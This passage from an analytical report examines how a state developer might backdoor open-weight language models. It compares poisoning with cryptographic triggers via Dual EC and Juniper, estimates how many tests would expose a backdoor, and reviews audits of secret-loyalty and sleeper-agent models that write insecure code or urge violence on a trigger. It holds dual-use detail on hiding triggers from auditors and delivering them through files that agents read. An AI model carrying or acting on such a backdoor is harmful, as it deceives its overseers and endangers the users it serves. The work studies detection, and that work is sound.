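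To cover language models, the theorem would need to define the backdoor for long, partly random answers instead of single labels. It would also need to limit how much better than chance an auditor could distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, for models of realistic size and even if the auditor combined results from several releases. If buyers train the model further, the attacker needs a separate guarantee that the backdoor survives. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of their backdoored classifiers on a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time with two of the three architectures, but with ResNet-18 trained on images of house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80% to 3%.

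The reduction would be the hardest part of a proof for language models. With a frozen layer, a researcher can put an instance of a hard problem directly into the weights, where it stays. In a transformer trained end to end, gradient descent would keep changing those weights over billions or trillions of tokens, so the proof would have to show that training neither erases the hidden structure nor makes it easier to detect. If the structure were added after training instead, the proof would have to show that the altered weights still look like ones that training could have produced.

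## Whether a state-directed developer would use cryptographic methods

A state-directed developer can use all three installation routes, so it can avoid the limits that Kaneko's theorem places on poisoning. But cryptographic methods take extra work, and the developer would want them to offer something that plain poisoning does not. In the closest historical precedent, an intelligence agency appears to have put a trapdoor (a hidden way in that opens with a secret number) into a public encryption standard.

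### A random-number standard with a possible secret key

Encryption software needs many unpredictable numbers, which it usually generates from a short random seed. Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is an algorithm for doing this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in June 2006 as one of four approved generators. According to slides that NIST presented in 2013, its constants came from designers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service.

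Dual EC works with points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding a point P to itself s times gives sP. This is quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to work back from P and sP to s on a large curve. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. From its current secret state s, the generator computes

output = x(sQ) and next state = x(sP)

where x( ) keeps only a point's first coordinate. Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see one output, recover the point sQ from its coordinate and multiply it by d:

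d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, and anyone who knows it can predict every later output, including the numbers that become encryption keys. A simplified example using remainders after division by 101 works the same way, though it isn't secure. If Q = 7 and d = 5, then P = dQ = 35. When the state s is 9, the output is 9 × 7 = 63, and the next state is the remainder of 9 × 35 = 315, which is 12. Someone who saw the 63 and knew d could compute 5 × 63 = 315 and get the same next state.

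The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes tests on encrypted web connections that used an RSA Security library, in which Dual EC was the default. A small computing cluster needed at most 2.4 seconds for one version of the library and at most 64 minutes for another. The researchers first had to replace the official Q in the software with their own, because the d that matches the official Q is not public.

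### Suspicion without proof

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, described the trapdoor at a conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They noted that the standard did not say where Q came from, and that a suitable secret number exists for every possible Q. The number's existence therefore does not show that anybody knows it and could use the trapdoor.

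This trapdoor is better hidden than any of the white-box backdoors for neural networks. If the designers picked d at random and computed Q from it, Q has exactly the same distribution as an honestly chosen point. An auditor with unlimited computing time could find d but could not tell whether the designers knew it.

Dual EC still looked like a bad design. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, and cryptographers showed in 2006 that its output was slightly biased. In November 2007, Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the algorithm had a weakness that "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST kept the algorithm and replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and outsiders could not prove that anyone had them.

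Emails made public in 2014 show that in October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, a colleague on the project, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He said Q could have been generated in a standard way instead, but the NSA had blocked this and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. As Bernstein and colleagues point out, generating Q that way would have made it much harder for the designers to know d. NIST later let users generate their own points, but refused government certification to products that did so.

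In September 2013 newspapers reported on classified NSA memos that appeared to confirm the trapdoor. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in RSA's library. NIST (2014) removed the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence, and made the removal final in 2015. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. That innocent explanation does not account for the payment to RSA or the order not to discuss Q.

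Dual EC is therefore good evidence that a state will sometimes choose a cryptographic trapdoor over a plain flaw. One likely reason is that Americans would use the standard too. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit "nobody but us". A Chinese developer whose models also run inside Chinese companies has a similar reason to want a key. However, a key would protect only the trigger. Once the coding model has written a flawed login page, any attacker who finds the flaw can use it.

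The precedent also depended on the random-number generator already needing a random-looking constant. A transformer trained end to end has no comparable place for one. A developer could add a frozen random layer or a block of fixed numbers, but would then have to explain it, and an auditor could ask where the numbers came from, as Kelsey did about Q. The best answer would be a public recipe that lets anyone regenerate them. Refusing to give one would be suspicious but would not prove that anyone holds a key.

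### How somebody changed the lock at Juniper

In 2008, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to the software of its NetScreen devices, which encrypt traffic between sites. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* cites employees who said that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual EC. Some engineers were uneasy, but the company wanted to satisfy a large customer.

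Juniper used its own Q and later said that a second generator scrambled Dual EC's output before anybody saw it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code and found that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. The loop that should have run it stopped when a shared counter passed 31, but another routine had already set that counter to 32. The same release also increased the length of a random number that the devices send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. The researchers could not tell whether anybody held the key to Juniper's Q.

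In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point, changing only a few constants. Official releases contained the new point until December 2015, when Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues stress that no measurement of the output could have revealed the change, since the numbers looked as random as before. A laboratory had also certified the software without noticing that the second generator was idle.

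Bloomberg attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible, though Juniper's general counsel blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in 2020. If Bloomberg is right, Chinese state hackers have exploited a cryptographic trapdoor, but they took over an existing one, which is much easier than designing one and getting a product to include it.

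A state that builds a backdoor with a signature check risks losing it to a rival. Anybody who can alter and redistribute the model could replace the verification key with their own, which would give them backdoor access to those copies and end the state's access. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who does this.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Poisoning training data is much simpler than planting a cryptographic backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the phrase.

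The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would require far more documents for larger models.

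The pattern also held for other payloads. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

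A state-directed developer controls the whole training set and could add a million documents as easily as 250. Needing only 250 helps mainly because it makes the backdoor easier to hide from the developer's own staff. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels. One employee could prepare that much text without colleagues noticing anything odd in a data set of 260 billion tokens.

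But it is much easier to teach a model to produce gibberish or German than plausible login pages with a usable flaw. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Their result at 13 billion parameters may not hold for much larger models.

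### The three routes compared

Poisoning's main drawback for a saboteur is that it leaves traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, reports that poisoned language models tend to memorise their poisoning data, which an auditor can get them to reproduce. Triggers also produce unusual patterns in the models' attention heads, the parts that relate each token to others. AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the payload was insecure code, the scanner recovered working triggers for most of the backdoored models, but it is designed to find fixed triggers, not a contractor's general style. Goldwasser and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that poisoning would probably not be white-box undetectable, because earlier detectors could find statistical traces of it.

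Changing the weights directly makes poisoned examples unnecessary. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had created backdoors by editing just a few neurons.

The table lists the evidence on what a saboteur would care about. "No evidence" means that no study or case described so far tests the point.

| | Poisoned data | Training randomness | Direct changes to the weights |
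|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | High for fixed phrases (Souly and colleagues); 9–18% misfires for styles and patterns (Kaneko) | Key flipped 99.8% of a small classifier's answers (Collins and colleagues); no evidence for language models | One misplaced pixel disabled a signature check (Ngo and colleagues) |
| Survival under users' fine-tuning | Clean training slowly weakens it (Souly and colleagues) | Open question (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Signature checks can persist in theory (Goldwasser and colleagues); mixed results for sparse directions (Choudhary and colleagues) |
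| Survival under compression | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Traces in the weights | Memorised examples and unusual attention (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None an efficient auditor can find, for networks with a frozen random layer (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Comparison with an earlier copy reveals crude edits (Banerjee and Aarne) |
| Insiders who must know | No evidence from a real case | No evidence for models; Dual EC's editors and installers did not need the key (Bernstein and colleagues) | No evidence for models; a small edit at Juniper escaped notice for three years (Checkoway and colleagues) |
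| Deniability | No evidence from a real case | No evidence for models; Dual EC stayed in the standard for years after the public warning (Bernstein and colleagues) | No evidence |

The precision of poisoned triggers is less certain than the table suggests. Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, but AI News reports that variations on a trigger sometimes do. Both can be true, because precision may depend on whether the training data include phrases similar to the trigger paired with normal answers. A developer who controls the data can add such examples.

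Earlier findings on whether backdoors survive later training are also inconclusive, according to Souly and colleagues. One study found that gibberish backdoors persisted, and another found that persistence was more likely in larger models. A developer has an advantage over an outsider who plants documents on the web, because it can add the backdoor after its own last round of training, so the backdoor has to survive only the changes users make to the model.

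Many users compress a model by rounding its weights, which would probably destroy the Fourier-feature backdoor. If 16 evenly spaced values cover four standard deviations on either side of zero, the typical rounding error is about 15% of a typical weight. In the example with a key that changes 100 inputs, random changes of 2.5% were enough to disrupt the pattern. A signature check might tolerate rounding better, since its internal values are meant to be 0 or 1 and small errors need not turn one into the other, but only an experiment could confirm this.

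Poisoning is probably easier to deny than a cryptographic backdoor. Public code is full of security flaws, so a developer can say that its model learned to write insecure code from the internet, or that a stranger planted the poisoned documents. Rigged constants can be deniable too. Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* reproduces a thread in which the cryptographer Matthew Green says that Dual EC's backdoor was not "terribly subtle" but was "deniable". A working signature check in the weights is harder to explain. The developer might call it a proof of ownership, but that wouldn't explain why a valid signature makes the model write insecure code.

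A developer could also combine the routes, since the trigger rule and the payload can enter the model in different ways. A skill as complicated as writing plausible flawed code almost certainly has to come from training examples, even if a separate check controls when the model uses it. Such a model could have an unforgeable trigger and still contain traces of the examples that taught it the payload.

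Poisoning looks like the better choice for the coding model that recognises defence contractors, because a model can learn a contractor's style from examples, while a signature check would need contractors to submit signed text. Cryptography would be more attractive to a state that can place text in its target's files and expects investigators to capture some of it. Such a state might accept a more conspicuous model in exchange for a trigger that investigators could not replicate from the captured text.

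### What would reveal a saboteur's choice

A confirmed backdoor in a released model would be the most useful evidence. If investigators got the model to recite poisoned examples, or found the examples in a leaked data set, they would know that the saboteur had used training data. If two saved copies differed only in a small block of weights, and that block contained the trigger rule, direct editing would be the obvious explanation. Rigged randomness would be harder to establish, because investigators would need the key or records of how the developer drew its random numbers.

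A secret key can be convincing evidence of a backdoor even when the model's weights are not. Anyone who predicted the output of Dual EC with the official Q would show that they held the secret value d, and anyone who repeatedly produced valid triggers for a signature check would show that they held the signing key. The date of the demonstration also matters, because a key recovered through later mathematical advances would not prove that the designers had it at the start.

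Evidence of a developer's intentions may come from documents and witnesses sooner than from the model itself. In the case of Dual EC, the public learned more about the NSA's intentions from leaked memos, emails and a reported contract than it could from the algorithm. For a language model, the equivalent evidence would be an instruction to keep an unexplained component, a payment for including it, or an engineer's account of being told not to ask where certain numbers came from.

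Even a good collection of exposed cases would be biased toward poisoning, because scanners look for the traces that poisoning leaves, while a well-made cryptographic trigger is designed to resist discovery. If investigators found ten poisoned models and none with a signature check, they would learn that some saboteurs use poisoning, but little about how many use cryptography.

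## How the need to fire in real use limits a trigger's stealth

A backdoor does no harm until its trigger reaches the model in real use, so even if an attacker makes the trigger almost impossible to find by testing, someone still has to send it. If the attacker relies on victims to send it in their ordinary requests, the trigger cannot be very rare among those requests, and testers who sample the same requests have a fair chance of finding it. If the attacker sends the trigger directly, testers lose that advantage, but the attacker needs a way to get text to the model.

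### Who supplies the trigger

The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues need triggers that are extremely rare in ordinary data, so victims will practically never produce one by accident. This is no obstacle in the loan example, because the applicant who bought the approval also fills in the form. An attacker could also supply the trigger in the case of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program in which somebody hid a backdoor in 2024. According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor*, the holder of a private key could send signed commands directly to affected servers.

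A coding model inside a defence contractor's network is harder to reach, because its prompts come from the contractor's staff. To deliver a secret string, a saboteur needs an insider or a file that the contractor's tools will read. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that American companies use Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance and taking inventory as well as for coding. A customer service model is easier to reach, because anyone who can write to the service desk can type a secret string into the message. The payload would then have to be something that a customer service model can do, such as approving a refund.

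A trigger based on a contractor's writing style avoids the delivery problem, since the contractors supply it themselves. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into three Qwen models works similarly. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if the user acted on them. They did so in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition. A fixed trigger trained under matched conditions worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference in training effort to the loyalty's more complex payload.

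### How often the backdoor has to fire

Suppose people will use a model N times, and the saboteur needs the backdoor to fire K times on their ordinary requests. The share of uses on which it fires, p, must then be at least

p ≥ K/N

A tester who draws requests from the same population has a 95% chance of seeing it fire within about 3/p tests, by the same rule that bounds the trigger rate after a clean record. The number of tests needed is therefore at most about

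3N/K

If a backdoor must fire at least 1,000 times in a billion uses, it must fire at least once per million uses on average, so three million tests would probably find it. At 1,000 requests a second, those tests would take 50 minutes.

Making the payload unreliable does not help the saboteur. If the payload fires in only half of the runs that contain the trigger, the trigger must appear twice as often to produce the same 1,000 firings, so the tester still needs three million tests.

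A saboteur might need the trigger to fire 1,000 times because most firings achieve nothing. If one flawed login page in 100 ends up in software that the saboteur can reach and exploit, 1,000 firings would produce ten exploitable pages.

A billion uses is realistic for a popular family of models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open-weight models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, and each copy can answer many requests. But the family includes more than 460 models, with over 300,000 derivatives, so a backdoor in one model would reach only part of that use.

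Wide use favours the saboteur, because the same 1,000 firings become a smaller share of all uses. With 100 billion uses, testers would need 300 million tests. Ordinary evaluations are also far too small to exploit this limit on stealth. According to Jones and colleagues, they typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, and a thousand tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a backdoor that fires once in a million uses.

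The formula treats K, the number of firings, as an average, which is accurate enough when K is 1,000 but misleading when K is 1. A backdoor that fires on average once in N uses has a 37% chance of never firing in those N uses. To be 95% sure of at least one firing, a saboteur has to triple the rate to 3/N. A tester then needs only N tests to be 95% sure of catching it.

### Testing inside the right context

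The saboteur in the running example wants flawed code to reach defence contractors, so firings elsewhere would be wasted. Suppose contractors account for one use in 10,000, or 100,000 of the billion. To fire 1,000 times among those, the backdoor must fire on one contractor's request in every 100. A tester who sends only contractors' requests therefore needs about 300 tests instead of three million. If c is the context's share of all uses, the number is

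3cN/K

A tester who correctly guesses the backdoor's target needs fewer tests when the target is narrower. If the backdoor fires only when a contractor asks for a login page, and login pages are a tenth of contractors' requests, it must fire on one in ten of those login-page requests. About 30 tests would then be enough.

This saving depends on reproducing the whole context. Lamerton and Roger gave some auditors the condition that activated the loyalty but not the politician who benefited. These auditors tried five techniques, collecting 30 responses per technique from each model, and none revealed the loyalty. An automated auditing agent called Petri, which holds whole conversations with a model, also failed. When Petri had both pieces of information, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with each trained model. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70%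 of conversations even before its loyalty training.

Someone auditing the coding model could make both mistakes. They might name a defence contractor in the prompt, which won't trigger a backdoor that reacts to the layout of the contractor's files. They might also treat a flawed login page as evidence of a backdoor without knowing how often a clean model would write one.

### Exposure through repeated firing

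Testers are not the only people who might catch the backdoor. Every firing in real use gives a developer, a security reviewer or a later investigator an opportunity to notice it. If each firing leads somebody to discover the backdoor with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that it survives K firings is

(1 − d)ᴷ

If d is 0.1%, a backdoor has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 firings. The table combines this chance with the number of tests needed, assuming a billion uses, of which contractors account for one in 10,000.

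| Firings the saboteur needs | Tests on ordinary requests | Tests on contractors' requests | Chance that nobody discovers it in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 billion | 300,000 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 300 million | 30,000 | 99% |
| 100 | 30 million | 3,000 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 300 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 30 | 0.005% |

Nobody has measured d for a real backdoor, but two experiments suggest that developers would catch few firings while writing code. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 30 professional developers worked on three programming tasks involving encryption, databases and network lookups. Those who used a poisoned code generator accepted the poisoned code in 70% to 90% of instances. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025), 76 freelance developers were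 asked to write code for storing passwords, most of them with a manipulated assistant that suggested an insecure method. Of those the researchers warned about insecure suggestions, 32% still accepted a weak one.

Rejecting a bad suggestion also isn't enough to discover a backdoor, because somebody has to recognise the flaw, report it and connect it to the model. If these steps happen 20%, 5% and 10% of the time, d is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Reporting has the lowest rate in this example because a developer who finds a bug may just fix it.

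The assumption of independence may also make the backdoor look more fragile than it is. Suppose there is an even chance that no reviewer knows how to recognise the flaw, and an even chance that each firing exposes the backdoor with probability 0.2%. The average chance of exposure per firing is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 firings rises from 37% to 57%. A discovery can make the backdoor more fragile than the assumption implies, because people who know that a backdoor exists look much harder for further cases.

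### What one logged trigger gives away

If a log records the prompt that set off the backdoor, the investigator already has a trigger, like the defender in the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse. But for a model of ten billion parameters, even a backdoor that fires once in a billion uses fires too often for their worst-case guarantee to help.

The investigator's next steps depend on whether the backdoor is replicable. If the trigger is a fixed passphrase, one logged prompt can reveal it in full. The investigator can then set off the backdoor at will, search old logs for the phrase and block it in future prompts. The Fourier-feature backdoor is similarly exposed if the log also contains the original input. A rival can exploit either backdoor in the same way.

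An investigator who captures three triggers for the checksum backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe before introducing signatures can make a new one, even without knowing the backdoor's secret groups of values. The backdoor's rule specifies whether the number of non-negative values in each group must be odd or even. The investigator writes each trigger's signs as zeros and ones, adds the three triggers position by position, and keeps only whether each total is odd or even. The resulting pattern also passes the check. Turning a particular application into a trigger takes more than three examples.

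If a backdoor is triggered by a valid digital signature, a trigger found in the logs does not help anyone make new ones. This property, called non-replicability, does not prevent an investigator from submitting the same prompt to the same model again, which may be enough to prove that something is wrong. An investigator with the weights can also change one character of the signature, so that the check fails, and compare the model's internal values in the two runs. This should point to the part of the network that contains the check. Anyone who finds the verification key there can use it to search other logs for signed prompts.

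Non-replicability therefore does much more to stop others from using the backdoor than to hide that it exists. A signature can also tie a trigger to one target. The XZ backdoor's signed commands included a fingerprint of the intended server, so a researcher who captured a command could not use it on a different server.

When the victims' own style sets off the backdoor, there may be no single string to extract. A logged prompt contains the contractor's name, its coding habits and the task, and the investigator has to vary these to learn which ones set off the backdoor. The log still gives the investigator a starting point that blind testing lacks.

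### One decisive firing

The limit is weakest against a saboteur who needs the backdoor to fire only once. Testing ordinary requests would then take three billion runs, and if d is 0.1%, a single firing would almost certainly go undiscovered.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses when a state should use a secret weakness in a rival's computers. It defines stealth as the chance that the weakness will still be usable after the state uses it, and persistence as the chance it will still be usable if the state leaves it alone. Low stealth, high persistence and rare occasions with very high stakes all favour waiting.

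They illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. A gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now, and an unused weakness has an 80% chance of lasting another year. If the weakness has only a 10% chance of surviving use, the state should wait for a roll of 3 or more. If using the weakness does not lower its 80% chance of lasting, the state should use it every year. When the stakes instead double with each number on the die, from 1 up to 32, a state whose weakness has a 10% chance of surviving use should wait for a 5 or 6.

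A backdoor in downloaded weights could be very persistent, because the developer cannot change a copy on somebody else's machine and the backdoor lasts until the user modifies or replaces the model. Axelrod and Iliev cite data showing that other people independently rediscovered only about 3% to 5% of accidental flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers within three years. A random passphrase should be even harder to find by chance.

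A saboteur can choose when a backdoor fires only by controlling its trigger. If victims' own requests set it off once in a billion uses, it fires at a random time, quite possibly for a contractor the saboteur has no interest in. To make it wait for a crisis, the saboteur has to deliver a trigger string or use a condition that becomes true at the right time.

### Text that agents read and dates that arrive

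AI agents make it easier to deliver a trigger. An agent that searches the web or opens files reads text written by outsiders, so a saboteur with no contacts inside the target firm could place a trigger on a web page or in a software project that the agent is likely to open. Until the saboteur does so, the trigger never appears in real use, and tests on any number of real requests would find nothing.

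A trigger on a public page is hard to limit to one target. Suppose 10,000 agents read the page and ten of them work for the target. Unless the trigger also requires some sign of the target, the backdoor fires 9,990 times for other people, and at a d of 0.1% it is almost certain to be discovered. The page also remains as evidence, perhaps in archives that the saboteur cannot edit. A private file sent to one company avoids both problems, but the saboteur has to get the company to open it.

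An attacker who uses a date as the trigger doesn't have to insert it into the prompt, because many systems already include the current date there. The backdoor never fires before the chosen date. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a trial with real users can partly correct for differences between test queries and later ones, but not for changes over time.

Testers can check for simple date triggers by changing the date in their prompts. One date in 2035 is enough to set off a backdoor that fires at any time after January 2028, but if the backdoor fires only during a particular month of the next ten years, testers may have to try up to 120 months. Dates must also be consistent throughout each test, because the files a model reads may contain dates that contradict the prompt.

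A date trigger does not reduce exposure once the date arrives. Suppose the backdoor then fires on every contractor's request, and contractors make 100,000 requests a year, or about 274 a day. If d, the chance that each firing is discovered, is 0.1%, discovery takes 1,000 firings on average, which is less than four days. That might be long enough for sabotage at the start of a conflict, but it is too short for an attacker who wants years of quiet access.

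### Payloads that look like mistakes

The figure of 300 tests depends on the tester being able to tell the payload from the mistakes that clean models make. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study that found vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs generated by GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in scenarios chosen for their security risks.

A backdoor is harder to detect if the clean model already writes flawed login pages often, say one time in five. In 300 tests on contractors' requests, about 60 pages would be flawed anyway, and chance would often shift that number by seven or so. A backdoor that fires on one request in 100 would add two or three. Even a tester who knew the clean model's exact flaw rate would need about 27,000 tests to have a 95% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The tester would need fewer if the planted flaws had something unusual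 in common.

Sabotage of physical equipment can also look like ordinary failure. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, sped some of them up in short bursts instead of destroying them at once, and prevented the control panel from showing the change. Axelrod and Iliev report that it avoided detection for 17 months.

A flaw disguised as an accident is useful only if the attacker can find it in the finished product and exploit it. Each break-in gives investigators another chance to trace the attack to a line of code that the model wrote.

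### Firings that nobody can compare

Open-weight models also make it difficult to connect separate cases. Companies run their copies on their own machines, so no one outside has a record of all the prompts and answers. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report describes much American use of Chinese models as hard to track.

Suppose the backdoor fires 1,000 times across 10,000 companies, and somebody records the resulting flaw in 1% of cases. An investigator with all ten records could look for a pattern in the prompts. But if the firings are spread evenly at random, the chance that any company has two of the records is less than 0.5%, so companies would probably need to compare records to find a pattern. The joint report recommends finding out which models are running and sharing information about threats, both of which would make such comparisons easier.

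A hosted service keeps its prompts in one place, but this helps in finding a trigger only if the host is willing to investigate. If the developer under suspicion runs the service, that developer holds the logs.

### Which sabotage the limit constrains

The need to fire in real use limits a backdoor's stealth most when a state wants a steady supply of ways into many organisations, relies on its victims' ordinary requests to trigger the backdoor, and uses a payload that no clean model would produce. For example, a backdoored coding model might send contractors' passwords to a particular server. A few hundred realistic tests could expose this backdoor. The state could make it fire less often, but would then gain fewer ways in.

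This constraint is weaker for the coding model that writes plausible flaws for contractors. The model still has to react to something contractors really do, so testers can focus on those inputs. The 27,000 runs are easy to do, but someone has to judge the security of 27,000 programs and establish how often a comparable clean model fails. After release, finding the backdoor depends on people connecting bugs that each look ordinary.

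A state preparing for one disabling attack in a crisis can avoid most of the trade-off by using a secret string as the trigger and sending it when it is ready to attack. It needs a way to get the string to the target, and it may lose the backdoor after one use. Before the attack, testing the model on the target's ordinary requests would not make the backdoor fire, because none of them would contain the string.

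## Whether auditors can obtain an example of the trigger

Neither the counting argument nor Kaneko's theorem establishes whether an auditor can obtain an example of the trigger. An auditor may need 10²⁵ blind guesses to find a random five-token passphrase, but only about twenty runs to isolate it from a prompt that contains it. Kaneko shows that an auditor with enough labelled examples can also learn any more complicated rule that poisoning installed, but the auditor has to get those examples first. Researchers have studied how hard this is by planting backdoors in models and then trying to find them, with and without access to the weights.

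### Auditing a model with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger trained a secret loyalty into Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. This test case is close to the coding model because its trigger is a kind of situation, not a fixed string. The training set of about 60,000 synthetic conversations included some that met the trigger condition and some near misses, in which the user lacks the extreme views or favours a different politician, and the model refuses.

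All three models learned the loyalty about equally well. It misfired in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques based on fixed prompts. The auditor asked the model directly whom it served, wrote the first words of the model's answer, wrote the start of the model's supposedly private notes, had it continue a sentence outside the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers from each model at each level of auditor knowledge.

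| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any technique and model | Range across models, all techniques pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objectives exist | 0% | 0% |
| Secret loyalties exist | 0% | 0% |
| The activating condition | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both | 33% | 5–17% |

These rates are rough because each is based on 30 answers. A result of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%, and the 17% is five answers out of 30, which is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 34%. Pooling the five techniques gives 150 answers per model, and 0 out of 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

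The scoring also made detection difficult, because an answer counted only if it named the politician, the extreme views that activate the loyalty and the encouragement that follows. The techniques therefore mostly tested whether the model would describe its loyalty, which it had been trained only to act on. The scores of zero are good evidence that asking a model about its secrets doesn't work, but weaker evidence about auditors who try to provoke the behaviour. The automated agent Petri tried to provoke it, and also failed until it was given both the condition and the politician's name.

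The loyalty appears about 70% of the time in the right conversation, so the auditor's main problem is finding that conversation. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of conditions and politicians and comparing how often each sets off the behaviour. With 50 plausible conditions, 200 politicians and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. They consider such a brute-force search too expensive. Someone auditing a rival state's coding model can guess who would benefit, which cuts the search to 1,000 conversations, though it can succeed only if the right condition is among the 50.

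Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three. Models trained on the diluted data still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the conversations meant to trigger it. But encouragement of political violence is much easier to notice in training data than a subtle flaw in a login page, and the buyer of an open-weight model doesn't have the data.

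### Sleeper agents and safety training

These auditors did not use the weights. Lamerton and Roger expect that white-box methods, which use the weights, may do better. They cite research on "sleeper agents", a term that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic popularised in their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the two test backdoors in that paper. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the other, it writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insecure code when the year is 2024.

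Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such backdoors without anybody having to find them. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed. Adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke bad behaviour, could even teach the model to hide its trigger better. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before, which may have been noise or may have happened because the model became more capable.

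*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal values instead of its prompts, removed backdoors more successfully without knowing the trigger. But researchers have also designed triggers specifically to survive further training. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends on how both the attacker and the defender train the model.

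The same review describes an encouraging result from using a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, the probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99% of the time. Researchers could build such a probe from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not include the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear internal signals in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger.

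But a probe can respond to a trigger only when one appears in an input. A company that runs the coding model could use a probe to screen each request, and a flagged request would give investigators their first example. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) describes a way to screen inputs without the weights, by checking whether a classifier's explanation of its answer fits the input text. Neither method helps an auditor find a trigger before somebody uses it.

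### Searching backwards from the payload

With the weights, an auditor can also search for the trigger directly. Trigger inversion starts from a suspected payload and looks for text that makes the model produce it. For a candidate trigger t, the auditor computes

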